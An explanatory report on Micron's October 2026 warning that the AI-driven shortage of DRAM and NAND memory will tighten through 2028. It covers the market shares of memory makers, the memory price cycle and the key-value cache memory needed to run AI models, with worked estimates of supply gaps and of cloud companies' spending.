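# Micron's October 2026 warning that the AI-driven memory shortage will worsen through 2028

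## Memory chips and the shortage before October 2026

Micron Technology, of Boise, Idaho, is the only large memory chip maker based in the United States. On September 30, 2026, it reported record quarterly results, and its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said that memory and storage would be "much tighter" in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026. By then a worldwide memory shortage, caused mainly by the construction of data centers for artificial intelligence, had lasted about a year. The shortage had multiplied the price of memory, which nearly every electronic device contains. The market research firm Gartner (2026) forecast in August that memory revenue would reach $837 billion in 2026, up from $220 billion in 2025. Memory would then make up 54% of all semiconductor revenue, up from 27% a year earlier.

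### What the chips do and how factories make them

Most computers use two kinds of memory chip. DRAM (dynamic random-access memory, usually called RAM) holds whatever the processor is working on. It is fast and loses its contents when the power goes off. NAND flash is slower but keeps its contents without power, so phones and solid-state drives use it for storage. A laptop sold with 16 gigabytes of memory and 512 gigabytes of storage has 16 gigabytes of DRAM and 512 gigabytes of NAND.

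High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a form of DRAM. Makers stack DRAM chips and place the stack beside an AI accelerator, a processor built to run or train AI models, such as Nvidia's data-center chips. Stacking raises performance and lowers power consumption, as Otto (2026) explains in *Micron*, but each bit of HBM takes more than three times the factory capacity of a bit of ordinary DRAM. The industry calls all other DRAM conventional DRAM, including the DDR4 and DDR5 modules in servers and PCs and the low-power LPDDR chips in phones.

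A chip factory, or fab, starts with wafers, thin discs of silicon on which its machines build many identical chips at once. The industry measures output in bits because chips differ in capacity. Eight bits make a byte, so the laptop's 16 gigabytes of DRAM are 128 gigabits. A fab's output in bits is the number of wafers, times the working chips on each wafer, times the bits on each chip. A maker that wants more bits can process more wafers, which takes more machines and more cleanroom, the dust-free space where the machines stand. Or it can move to a newer manufacturing process, called a "node", that fits more bits into the same area. Micron's move from one node to the next in 2022 raised bit density by more than 35%, according to its *Fiscal Q1 2023 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2022).

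### Who makes them

Micron and the South Korean companies Samsung and SK hynix together take about 87% of the world's DRAM revenue. For July to September 2026, the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce put Samsung at 37.8%, SK hynix at 28.7% and Micron at 20.6% of a market worth $192.6 billion that quarter, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*, a series from the rival firm Counterpoint Research, shows the four largest makers' shares over a year. The last column comes from Counterpoint's November figures, which the Korean journalist 박 (2026) reported in *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*.

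| Share of DRAM revenue | Jul–Sep 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–Jun 2026 | Jul–Sep 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 33% | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| SK hynix | 33% | 29% | 25% | 29% |
| Micron | 26% | 22% | 24% | 21% |
| CXMT | 5% | 8% | 10% | 9% |

The Chinese challenger, CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies), nearly doubled its share in a year, and its revenue for July to September was about seven times that of a year earlier. It grew first on phone memory, but in the second quarter of 2026 it earned more from servers than from phones for the first time, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26*. TrendForce's *Server DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* describes how the Korean and American makers were reserving their capacity for their main cloud customers, while Chinese suppliers grew on domestic demand and on government policies that favor local parts. CXMT is weaker in the most expensive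 products, and Counterpoint expects its share to slip further as the other makers ship more HBM4, the newest generation of HBM.

NAND has more suppliers than DRAM. Samsung led in the third quarter of 2026 with 28% of revenue, followed by SK hynix with 19%, while Japan's Kioxia had 15% and China's YMTC 13%, according to Counterpoint figures reported in *3분기 글로벌 낸드 매출 역대 최대⋯삼성전자 1위* (권, 2026). Micron also sells NAND, but most of its revenue comes from DRAM.

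### Prices and the memory cycle

Large buyers such as PC makers, phone makers and cloud companies usually negotiate a contract price with a memory maker each quarter, and negotiations can run well into the quarter. The spot price, paid for immediate delivery, reacts faster to news. HBM is sold differently, and by December 2025 Micron had agreed the price and volume of its entire 2026 HBM output. Across all types, DRAM sold for an average of $1.90 per gigabit in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint. At that price, the laptop's 16 gigabytes would cost about $243.

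Memory prices have always swung widely. In *Statement of Senator Ron Wyden Before the United States*, Wyden, a US senator, described "boom-bust cycles" in which all DRAM makers rise and fall together. He was arguing for the Korean maker Hynix (now SK hynix) in a 2003 trade dispute, but few people in the industry would disagree with his description.

This is partly because the products are nearly interchangeable. Makers build to common standards, so a DDR5 module from Samsung does the same job as one from Micron, and buyers who have a choice take the cheaper one. When supply runs even a little ahead of demand, every maker has to cut its price to match the lowest.

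New supply also arrives years after the decision to build it. According to Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), the company planned to start building its second Idaho fab in 2026 and have it running by the end of 2028. It expected its first New York fab to supply chips only from 2030. By the time a fab ordered when prices were high produces wafers, the market has changed, and competitors who responded to the same prices may well be adding supply at the same time.

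Once a fab is built, its owner has a strong incentive to keep it running, because the buildings and machines are already paid for and idling them saves little more than materials and power. Micron's *Increasing demand and disciplined supply improving industry outlook* (2023) reports $7.76 billion in depreciation and amortization, the accounting cost of assets it had already bought, for the year to August 2023. That was half the company's revenue. A chipmaker in this position may therefore keep producing at prices that don't cover its total costs, which prolongs the glut.

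Micron's fiscal year ends around the start of September. Fiscal 2025 closed on August 28, 2025, and fiscal 2026, which had 53 weeks, closed on September 3, 2026. The first quarter of fiscal 2026 ran roughly from September to November 2025. "Calendar 2026" means January to December 2026.

The last bust came in 2022 and 2023. PC sales fell by a high-teens percentage in 2022 and smartphone sales by about 10%, by Micron's estimates, and customers who had stocked up on chips stopped ordering. Demand for DRAM bits grew by only a few percent that year, while supply grew by a mid-teens percentage, close to its usual rate. Between September and November 2022, Micron shipped about 25% fewer DRAM bits than in the previous quarter, at prices more than 20% lower, and its DRAM revenue fell by 41%. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the goods sold, dropped 17 percentage points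 in three months, to 22.9%. The company held $8.4 billion of inventory, enough for 214 days.

By late December Micron had cut the number of wafers it started by about 20% and lowered its planned investment for the fiscal year to between $7.0 and $7.5 billion, about 40% less than it had spent the year before. It also planned to cut about a tenth of its roughly 48,000 staff (Fortune, 2022). Because a wafer takes months to pass through a fab, Micron did not expect the production cuts to take full effect on supply until the spring of 2023. It expected the idle capacity to cost about $460 million for the fiscal year.

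In the worst quarter, which ended on March 2, 2023, Micron lost $2.31 billion, wrote $1.43 billion off the value of its unsold chips and had a gross margin of −32.7%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron Loses $2.312 Billion as Demand for DRAM and 3D NAND Nosedives*. Micron's *Fiscal Q2 2023 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2023) described the downturn as the industry's worst in 13 years. Revenue fell from $30.76 billion in fiscal 2022 to $15.54 billion in fiscal 2023, and a profit of $8.69 billion became a loss of $5.83 billion. Gross margin for the year fell from 45.2% to −9.1%, which means Micron's chips cost more to make than they sold for, even before the company paid for research or office staff.

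The bust left the industry with less wafer capacity for the next boom. By September 2023 Micron had cut wafer starts by nearly 30% from their 2022 peak and did not expect to reverse the cut soon. It had moved some of the idle machines to newer nodes, where each wafer requires more steps, so the same machines processed fewer wafers. In its *Fiscal Q4 2023 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2023), Micron called this a "structural reduction" in capacity and assumed that competitors had done much the same. The loss in output was smaller than the loss in wafers, since each wafer on a newer node carries more bits. Still, Micron warned in the same remarks that capacity would take a long time to add back and that HBM was about to absorb an outsized share of it.

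### From recovery to shortage

Micron (2025) reported that its revenue recovered to $25.11 billion in fiscal 2024 and reached a record $37.38 billion in fiscal 2025, when it made a profit of $8.54 billion. Between April and June 2025, PC makers, phone makers and cloud companies increased their buying, DRAM makers' inventories shrank, and contract prices for most products began to rise again, according to I-Connect007's *2Q25 DRAM Revenue Jumps 17.1%, SK hynix Expands Market Share*.

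At first this looked like an ordinary upswing. Micron's *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), from September 23, described DRAM supply as "tight" and reported that the company's DRAM prices had risen by a low double-digit percentage between June and August. Micron expected supply to tighten further in 2026. Memory makers had little stock left, and new wafer capacity was taking longer to build. Customers also still wanted older DDR4 and LPDDR4 chips, which kept some production lines from moving to newer nodes.

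Then demand exceeded the forecasts. In September Micron expected the number of servers sold worldwide to grow by about 10% in 2025. By December it expected growth in the high teens. TrendForce revised its price forecasts even faster. It had first expected conventional DRAM contract prices to rise 8–13% in the last quarter of 2025. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025), published on October 29, raised that forecast to 18–23%, and four weeks later TrendForce (2025) was forecasting 45–50%.

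AI caused much of this, though the extra orders went well beyond HBM. As AI companies moved from training models to running them for users, cloud companies began adding general-purpose servers, which use ordinary DRAM modules, alongside the specialized AI machines. TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026) attributes the sharp rise in conventional DRAM prices at the end of 2025 to this demand.

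On December 17 Micron said industry supply would stay "substantially short" of demand for the foreseeable future. Its DRAM prices had risen about 20% between September and November, while the number of bits it shipped barely increased. It said it could not meet demand in any of its markets. It raised its planned investment for fiscal 2026 from $18 billion to about $20 billion, but expected to ship only about 20% more bits in calendar 2026 than in 2025.

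The steepest price increase came at the start of 2026. In February TrendForce forecast that conventional DRAM contract prices would rise by 90–95% in the first quarter. Combined with the 45–50% rise it had forecast for the previous quarter, that implies prices nearly three times those of summer 2025. DRAM industry revenue then rose 59.5% in the second quarter, according to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026). By then even older chips were scarce. The Taiwanese makers Nanya and Winbond, which sell the DDR3 and DDR4 chips that the big three were moving away from, increased their DRAM revenue by 68% and 76% that quarter.

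TrendForce expected conventional contract prices to rise more slowly in July to September, by 13–18%. North American cloud companies had already signed multiyear supply agreements, and Evertiq gives their further orders for server modules as the main reason contract prices rose in the quarter. DRAM revenue was nearly five times that of a year earlier. Very little of this increase came from volume, as bit shipments rose only about 4% in the quarter. If the industry was shipping about a fifth more bits than a year earlier, as Micron had forecast for 2026 as a whole, the average price per bit had roughly quadrupled.

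HBM revenue almost doubled over the same twelve months, but its share of the DRAM market shrank, according to Counterpoint figures in 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). Revenue from DDR memory, the kind in ordinary servers and PCs, rose by 500%.

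## What Micron said about 2027 and 2028

Micron gave its warning about 2027 and 2028 in the prepared remarks it published for its quarterly results call on September 30. Mehrotra expected conditions in memory and storage, meaning DRAM and NAND, to be "much tighter in calendar 2027 and 2028 than they were in 2026", according to *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says* (Swain, 2026). He added that Micron had no "line of sight to when supply and demand will return to balance", even with the cleanroom space the industry plans to add.

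Micron's comparison with 2026 is a forecast. By early 2029, anyone with data on orders, stocks and prices will be able to judge it, provided they agree on what "tighter" means. The remark about line of sight describes only how far ahead Micron can see, and no later event could prove it wrong because it gives no date for the end of the shortage.

Slashdot's *Micron Projects Tightening RAM Shortages Through 2028 As It Generates Record Profit* (2026) also quotes Mehrotra as seeing "greater tightness in the industry in 2027 and in 2028 versus 2026" and an environment that is "only getting tighter". These phrases probably come from his answers to analysts, since they restate a point from the prepared remarks in more conversational language. They omit the earlier "much", but "in the industry" shows that he meant the whole market and not just Micron's own orders. He also told the analysts that Micron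 had already committed more than 75% of its 2027 output and that most of its discussions with customers now concerned 2028.

Some reports wrongly say Mehrotra was talking about fiscal 2027 and 2028, including Ehsan's *Micron Blew Past Estimates and Says It Can't See When the Memory Shortage Ends* (2026) and 鲍's *美光电话会*, an account of the call for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. If he had meant fiscal years, the tighter period would already have started when he spoke, and the forecast would end around the start of September 2028 instead of at the end of that year.

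Mehrotra compared each of the two years with 2026, not with each other. Several headlines describe the shortage as tightening "through 2028", including Swain's and that of Morales (2026), *Micron projects tightening RAM shortages through 2028 as it generates record profit*. A reader would take this to mean that 2028 will be worse than 2027. But the sentence in the prepared remarks would still be true if 2028 were a little easier than 2027 and much tighter than 2026. Mehrotra's phrase "only getting tighter" is closer to the headlines, but he attached no year to it.

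Micron did not say how large the gap between supply and demand would be in 2027 or 2028, and it did not forecast DRAM or NAND prices. It did give two hints about prices, though neither covers 2028. Mehrotra said that Micron had sold a large part of its 2027 HBM at prices "much higher than 2026", as Ehsan reports. The chief financial officer, Mark Murphy, expected gross margin for fiscal 2027 to be lowest in the first quarter, which leaves little room for prices to fall before September 2027 unless costs fall too.

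### How the forecast moved

In December 2025 Micron expected DRAM and NAND supply to stay tight "through and beyond calendar 2026", but it did not say how long after 2026 the shortage would last.

The forecast had hardly changed by March 18, 2026, when Micron's *Fiscal Q2 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2026) again described both markets as tight "beyond calendar 2026". But Micron now described the current shortage in stronger terms, as an "unprecedented gap between supply and demand", and expected NAND demand to stay well above what it could supply for the foreseeable future. It also slightly raised its forecast for the industry's 2026 DRAM shipments, so the stronger language came from more confidence about demand rather than more pessimism about supply.

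On May 20 Manish Bhatia, who runs Micron's global operations, spoke at a J.P. Morgan technology conference. S&P Global (2026) summarized him as expecting supply constraints to last "well beyond calendar 2026". Adding "well" slightly strengthened Micron's earlier wording, and a larger change came a month later.

On the June call Micron extended its forecast of tight conditions by a full year, saying it expected them "to persist beyond calendar 2027". Mehrotra expected the industry's supply "to improve gradually in 2028", but said in the same sentence that Micron could not foresee when supply would catch up with demand. TechSpot took this to mean that supply conditions would improve around 2028. The shortage would still get worse that year if demand grew by more bits than supply, so the improvement is easy to misread as a forecast of relief. Fortune (2026) put more emphasis on Micron's uncertainty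 about when supply would catch up, and reported it as an extension of the company's forecast.

The most quoted phrase of September 30 was therefore three months old. Morales puts it directly under the headline, and Ehsan calls it the more important news of the day, ahead of the results. The new information was Micron's forecast that the memory market would be much tighter in both 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, when the company was already turning away orders in every market. Its June forecast that the shortage would continue past 2027 had still allowed for a slow easing from the worst months of 2026.

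When Mehrotra discussed the shortage in June, he also spoke of gradual improvement in 2028. In September he cautioned that output from a new DRAM or NAND fab becomes meaningful only "a few quarters after initial output", so a fab that opens on time in 2028 may do little for customers that year.

According to 鲍, Mehrotra attributed the change to demand, which he said had strengthened since the June call, with customers repeatedly asking for more. He described a structural gap between the growth rates of supply and demand. That is a stronger claim than a gap in volume, because the shortfall grows each year until one of the rates changes.

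Micron does not seem to have softened the forecast by late November. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Micron CEO says memory supply gets even tighter in 2027 and 2028* (2026) features a social media post by the technology analyst Beth Kindig, which appeared on the site's homepage on November 23. Kindig quotes Mehrotra as saying that 2027 and 2028 "will be even tighter than 2026", but names no event, so it isn't clear when or where he said it. He began with "We have said before", so he was probably repeating the earlier forecast. The quote adds no figures and does not extend the forecast beyond 2028.

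### What "tighter" can mean

"Tightness" has no standard measure. It can mean the gap in bits between what customers want and what memory makers ship, the share of orders the makers fill, the inventory they hold, or prices. These often move together, but over the past year they haven't always.

The gap between supply and demand and the share of orders filled are the most direct measures of the shortage, but they are also the hardest to observe. In a shortage, industry statistics record what makers shipped rather than what customers wanted, so the size of the gap can't be worked out from shipments alone. In December 2025, Micron estimated 2025 growth in demand for DRAM bits at a low-20s percentage. For 2026 it forecast growth in shipments instead, because supply rather than demand would determine the total.

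Demand also depends on price. Swain reports that TrendForce found cloud companies and server makers had moved some servers from memory modules of 96 and 128 gigabytes to modules of 32 and 64 gigabytes since the first half of 2026. When a buyer settles for a smaller module than it wanted, the difference is no longer counted as unmet demand. High prices can therefore close the measured gap between supply and demand even if supply doesn't grow.

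Inventory is easier to see, and Micron reports it in days, roughly how long the chips on hand would last at the current rate of sales. It fell from 214 days in the last bust to 126 in November 2025 and 123 at the end of February 2026, with DRAM below 120 both times. On September 30 Murphy described inventory and supply as "extremely tight". But a chipmaker's inventory includes wafers still in the fab, so it cannot get close to zero even in a severe shortage, and once it is this low it is a poor guide to how tight the market is. Between November and February it fell by only three days, while Micron's DRAM prices rose by a mid-60s percentage.

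Prices react more, but they are ambiguous. Micron's DRAM prices rose about 20% between September and November 2025, by a mid-60s percentage over the winter, and by a high-teens percentage between June and August 2026. NAND prices rose by a mid-teens percentage, then a high-70s percentage, and then about 30% over the same periods. Prices were higher in the summer of 2026 than in the winter, which suggests that the market had become tighter, but they rose fastest in the winter, which suggests that the shortage was worst then.

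Micron's new contracts will make its prices an even weaker guide to the shortage. The largest of the multiyear agreements it had signed by June cap the price of existing products at roughly the market level of spring 2026. If the shortage worsens, prices under those agreements cannot rise to reflect it, and customers who want more bits than their contracts promise will not get them at the contract price. Micron's average selling price could therefore rise slowly through 2027 even if Mehrotra is right about the shortage.

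### Micron's figures for unmet demand

In December 2025 Mehrotra said that Micron could meet only half to two-thirds of demand, Tom's Hardware reported. He gave the same range for "key customer demand" in an interview on March 19, 2026, according to *Micron (NASDAQ: MU) Reports Strong Q2 as AI Demand Strains Supply*, an article on Value the Markets, a small investing site.

If Micron can fill only "half to two-thirds" of demand, customers want between 50% more than it can ship and twice as much. Micron gave the same range in December and March, though in that time it began to call the gap unprecedented. Little may have changed, or the range may be too broad to register a change. The ratio of demand to Micron's shipments could have risen by a third over those months and still stayed within the range.

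The figure also doesn't translate directly into an industry-wide shortage. A customer that gets two-thirds of its order from Micron may find some of the rest at Samsung or SK hynix. If it placed the same order with all three, they all count the same demand. Customers who expect to receive half of what they ask for also have a reason to ask for more than they need. Micron can't easily tell which orders customers would keep if supply were plentiful. Even an accurate count of unfilled orders is therefore more likely to overstate the shortage than understate it, although it misses the demand of buyers who have already given up and ordered less.

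Still, the figure is good enough for a rough calculation. Micron expects DRAM and NAND shipments to grow by a low-to-mid-20s percentage in each of the next two years, so we can assume 23%. If makers ship 100 units of memory in 2026 and customers want 150, which matches the upper, less severe end of Mehrotra's range, the shortage is 50 units, or a third of demand. Two years of 23% growth would raise supply to about 151 units (100 × 1.23 × 1.23). Whether the shortage worsens depends on how fast demand grows over the same two years.

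| Yearly growth in demand | Demand in 2028 (units) | Gap in 2028 (units) | Share of demand unmet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 198 | 47 | 24% |
| 23% | 227 | 76 | 33% |
| 30% | 254 | 102 | 40% |
| 40% | 294 | 143 | 49% |

If demand grows as fast as supply, the gap widens by half, from 50 units to 76, while customers still get two-thirds of their orders. Micron could call that market tighter based on the size of the gap, or unchanged based on the share of orders filled. With 15% demand growth, the gap barely shrinks, although the share of unmet demand falls by almost ten percentage points. At 30%, the market is tighter by both measures, and at 40%, customers go without nearly half of what they want.

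The size of the shortage in 2028 depends as much on the gap between supply and demand in 2026 as on how fast demand grows. If supply had matched demand in 2026, demand growth of 30% a year would leave only about 10% of orders unfilled by 2028. If half of demand was already unmet in 2026, which is the severe end of Mehrotra's range, the same growth would leave 55% unfilled.

The calculation also helps explain why Micron has no date for the return to balance. With a third of demand unmet in 2026, supply growing at 23% a year would catch up by 2028 only if demand grew by less than half a percent a year. On the most natural reading of Mehrotra's forecast, the share of unmet orders will become "much" larger, which would require demand to grow well above 23% a year for two years. That is faster than the low-20s percent growth in DRAM demand that Micron estimated for 2025, when the shortage began.

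## Why AI data centers need so much memory

While a language model answers a request, it needs fast memory for its weights, the billions of numbers fixed during training, and for its key-value cache, a running record of the text in each conversation. The weights take up the same space however many people use the model, while the cache grows with every user and every word. AI data centers also need ordinary DRAM for the processors that run the software around the model, and solid-state drives for data that does not fit in DRAM.

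### Weights and the key-value cache

For example, Llama 3.1 70B, whose design Meta published in 2024, has 70.6 billion weights. At two bytes each, they fill 141 GB. Operators often round them to one byte each, which halves the total to 71 GB with little loss of quality. The server copies the weights from a solid-state drive into the HBM of one or more accelerators, where they stay while the model is in service.

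The software splits a user's text into tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. The accelerator processes the whole question at once, then produces the answer one token at a time. For each new token, it must read all of Llama's weights again. Nvidia's B200 accelerator reads its HBM at about 8 terabytes (TB) a second, so reading the 141 GB of weights takes about 18 milliseconds. A lone user could therefore get at most 57 tokens a second, however fast the chip calculates. A good server's ordinary DRAM delivers around 0.6 TB a second, which would lower the limit to about four tokens a second.

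Reading 141 GB to produce one token for one user is wasteful, so operators serve many users together, and each pass through the weights produces the next token for all of them. But each user needs a separate cache, and the HBM left over after storing the weights limits how many caches fit.

The cache exists because of how these models use earlier text. In each of the model's layers, every token gets a "key", which later tokens use to judge how relevant it is, and a "value", which carries the information they take from it. Keys and values do not change once the accelerator has computed them. It stores them so that it does not have to process the whole conversation again for each new token. The size of the cache is:

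bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per value × tokens

The accelerator stores both a key and a value for every token. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads (parallel sets of keys and values) of 128 numbers, usually stored in two bytes each. Each token therefore takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about a third of a megabyte, where the first 2 counts the key and the value. The same token takes about four bytes as plain text.

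| Length of each conversation | Cache for 1 user | Cache for 10 users | Cache for 100 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 0.3 GB | 3 GB | 33 GB |
| 8,000 tokens | 2.6 GB | 26 GB | 262 GB |
| 32,000 tokens | 10 GB | 105 GB | 1,049 GB |
| 128,000 tokens | 42 GB | 419 GB | 4,194 GB |

The caches for 100 people's conversations, each 8,000 tokens (about 6,000 words) long, take up nearly twice as much memory as the model's weights do at two bytes per weight. If each conversation is 128,000 tokens long, close to the longest text the model accepts, the caches take up about 30 times as much memory as the weights.

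Training a model takes more memory per copy than running it for users. During training, the accelerators usually hold about 16 bytes for each weight, because they also store the latest correction to it and several running averages that guide the next one. Excluding intermediate results, a model of Llama's size needs 1.1 TB for training, eight times what its weights take up when it runs for users. But a company trains a model once, on one cluster, and may then run thousands of copies of it.

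### HBM in each accelerator and rack

Nvidia has raised the HBM in its main data-center accelerator from 80 GB to 288 GB in four years. The last column of the table shows the effect for Llama 3.1 70B with one-byte weights, assuming all the HBM left after loading the weights goes to caches of 8,000 tokens.

| Accelerator | Type of HBM | Capacity | 8,000-token conversations that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
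| H100 | HBM3 | 80 GB | 3 |
| H200 | HBM3E | 141 GB | 26 |
| B200 | HBM3E | up to 192 GB | 46 |
| B300 | HBM3E | 288 GB | 82 |
| Rubin | HBM4 | 288 GB | 82 |

A Rubin has 3.6 times as much HBM as an H100 but can handle 27 times as many conversations at once, because the model's weights take up most of the H100's memory and only a quarter of the Rubin's. Operators earn more from each accelerator when it serves more people, so they have good reason to pay for extra HBM even at high prices.

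Rubin has no more HBM than the B300, though it reads that memory much faster. The next increase in capacity may come from taller stacks. Rubin's 288 GB consists of eight 36 GB stacks, which Micron began shipping in volume for Rubin in early 2026. Micron has also given customers samples of a 48 GB stack, which has 16 layers of DRAM instead of 12. Eight of those would hold 384 GB.

Large models don't fit in one accelerator. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, needs at least three of Nvidia's Rubin accelerators just to hold its weights at one byte each. Nvidia therefore sells whole racks whose accelerators can share their memory. Its Vera Rubin NVL72 rack has 72 Rubin accelerators with a total of 20.7 TB of HBM. It also has 36 Vera processors with up to 54 TB of low-power DRAM, the kind used in phones. The rack can therefore hold more than twice as much low-power DRAM as HBM,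 but the HBM probably still takes more factory capacity to make, since each bit of it needs more than three times as much.

At the average DRAM price for the third quarter of 2026, the 54 TB would cost about $820,000. A full rack contains as much DRAM as about 6,200 flagship phones, which typically have 12 GB each.

The low-power DRAM is new to data centers and comes on small replaceable boards called SOCAMMs. According to Micron, it draws a third of the power of standard server modules, and the company's latest modules allow 2 TB for each processor, four times as much as a year earlier. Futurum's *Micron Q3 FY 2026* (2026), an analysts' note written partly with AI, describes reliability and servicing problems that memory makers still have to solve because they did not originally design this DRAM for servers.

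### Agents, ordinary servers and storage

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using software tools. A coding agent might spend several hours opening files, changing them, running tests, reading the error messages and trying again. The software adds each file and message to the text the model works from, so the cache keeps growing. The cache also has to be kept much longer than that of an ordinary chat.

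If a chatbot running Llama 3.1 70B takes 30 seconds to answer a question in an 8,000-token conversation, its cache occupies 2.6 GB of memory for that time. The cache of an agent that works for three hours with an average of 64,000 tokens occupies 21 GB for 360 times as long. Measured as memory multiplied by time, the agent's use is nearly 2,900 times the chatbot's. This assumes that the cache stays in HBM throughout, but a sensible operator would move it elsewhere while the agent waits for tools to finish.

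During those waits, the operator can delete the cache and compute it again later, which takes up accelerator time, or move it out of HBM into ordinary DRAM or onto a solid-state drive. A 128,000-token cache of 42 GB would take about 1.5 seconds to read back from a very fast drive, and one of Micron's 122 TB drives could hold about 2,900 such caches. In March 2026, Micron named storing caches on drives as one reason data centers' demand for NAND was accelerating, along with databases that AI systems search by meaning and the replacement of hard disks with solid-state drives. Micron's revenue from data-center drives more than doubled from the previous quarter to over $5 billion in March to May 2026, though much of the increase came from higher prices.

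Agents also need ordinary computers, because the programs they use, such as test suites and web browsers, run on general-purpose processors. If each agent gets a virtual computer with 4 GB of DRAM, a thousand agents need 4 TB, none of it HBM. Micron told analysts in June that agents were changing data centers from racks of accelerators alone to a mix that also includes racks of ordinary processors to run programs and racks of storage for the agents' growing text. Otto reports that Nvidia designed the Vera processor largely for this work. In July TrendForce still considered ordinary servers with standard modules the main memory platform for agents, because these servers handle many tasks at once.

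HBM would account for little more than a tenth of DRAM revenue in 2027, based on two forecasts. Futurum reports that Micron expects worldwide HBM sales to pass $100 billion that year, a year earlier than it previously expected. TrendForce forecast in May that total DRAM revenue would be $903 billion. HBM's share may grow, as Micron expects demand for it to rise faster than demand for conventional DRAM through 2028, according to 鲍.

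### Data centers' share of memory

In March 2026, Micron said it expected calendar 2026 to be the first year in which data centers accounted for more than half of the world's demand for DRAM and NAND bits. In June, it added that shipments to data centers would be more than double those of two years earlier.

These two statements suggest that data centers took roughly three-quarters of the growth in memory supply between 2024 and 2026. This estimate assumes that the whole industry shipped about 50% more bits in 2026 than in 2024, which fits Micron's growth figures. For every 100 units of memory shipped in 2024, the industry would then have shipped 150 in 2026, with at least 75 going to data centers. If that was twice their earlier amount, data centers had about 37 units in 2024 and took about 38 of the 50 added units. The other 12 or so would have given all other buyers about 20% more memory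 over two years.

Micron's figure covers all data centers, including those running websites and company databases, so AI's own share is smaller. The two can't be cleanly separated, because the same server may run a database for an AI agent in the morning and one for a shop in the afternoon. But counting bits understates how much factory capacity data centers use, because a bit of HBM takes more capacity to make than a bit of phone memory.

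### What the technology companies are spending

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend a combined $720 billion to $740 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). In January they planned to spend about $640 billion.

| Company | Plan in January 2026 | Plan in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
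| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

The four spent over $210 billion between July and September, 84% more than a year earlier. A Reuters report carried by KSL, *Micron forecasts quarterly revenue, profit above estimates on AI memory demand*, uses the term "AI infrastructure" for a similar total, more than $730 billion in spending by Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet and others. That term slightly overstates the spending on AI, since Amazon's figure also includes warehouses and some of the servers have nothing to do with AI.

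In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that memory (DRAM and NAND) would make up 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. It expected their total capital spending to grow 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027. TrendForce put the nine largest companies' spending at about $1.3 trillion in 2027, which implies around $870 billion in 2026.

If both estimates cover the same companies, those companies would pay about $410 billion for memory in 2026. That is roughly half of the $837 billion in memory revenue that Gartner forecast for the year, which is consistent with Micron's figure for the data centers' share of bits. The 2027 estimate is harder to believe. Memory would cost the nine companies about $880 billion, more than Gartner expected the whole world to spend on it in 2026. Their spending on everything else, including accelerators, buildings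 and power equipment, would fall by about a tenth, from $460 billion to roughly $420 billion. Cloud companies planning such a cut would hardly need so much more memory. More likely, either the estimate of memory's share of spending is too high or the estimate of total spending is too low.

Most of the increase in memory's share of capital spending comes from higher prices. Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026) reports that contract prices for server DRAM rose 64% in the second half of 2025. Capital spending is therefore a poor measure of how much computing the companies are adding. TrendForce estimates that this spending will roughly double in 2026, while Micron expected the number of servers sold worldwide to grow by a high-teens percentage.

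### How buyers get by with less

Cloud companies have not bought less memory as prices rose, but they have changed how they use it. TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026) reports that they have switched some servers to smaller RDIMMs, the standard server memory modules. For example, a server with sixteen 64 GB modules has 1,024 GB of memory, half as much as one with sixteen 128 GB modules, so the same supply of DRAM equips twice as many servers.

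In March, Micron expected the number of servers sold in 2026 to grow by a low-teens percentage. In June, it raised its forecast to a high-teens percentage. It attributed the increase partly to slower growth in DRAM per server, as customers tried to build as many machines as possible from the memory they could get.

TrendForce attributes the smaller modules partly to cost and partly to the supply of processors. Its *DRAM Market Bulletin* (June 24, 2026) also reports that cloud companies ordered more of the smaller modules in anticipation of a worse shortage. So the change in module size does not reliably show that they wanted less memory in total.

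Engineers can also shrink the key-value cache by reducing factors in the formula. A model can have fewer key-value heads, store each number in fewer bytes, keep fewer tokens, or do without a growing cache in some of its layers. Researchers have saved a lot of memory with each approach.

DeepSeek's models store one short, compressed list of numbers per token in each layer and reconstruct the keys and values from it. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Chenggang Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that this takes 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Even the much smaller Llama 3.1 70B needs more than four times as much memory per token as DeepSeek's design. However, a company has to choose this design before training a model, because adding it later is difficult.

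Storing the cache in fewer bits works with existing models. *TurboQuant* (Zandieh, Daliri, Hadian and colleagues, 2025) cut each number from 16 bits to 3.5, making the cache 4.6 times smaller, with no loss of quality in tests. Cutting to 2.5 bits caused a slight loss. *KVzip* (Jang-Hyun Kim and colleagues, 2025) instead discarded the keys and values that a model needed least to reconstruct its text. This shrank the cache to between a third and a quarter of its original size, with little effect on the model's answers.

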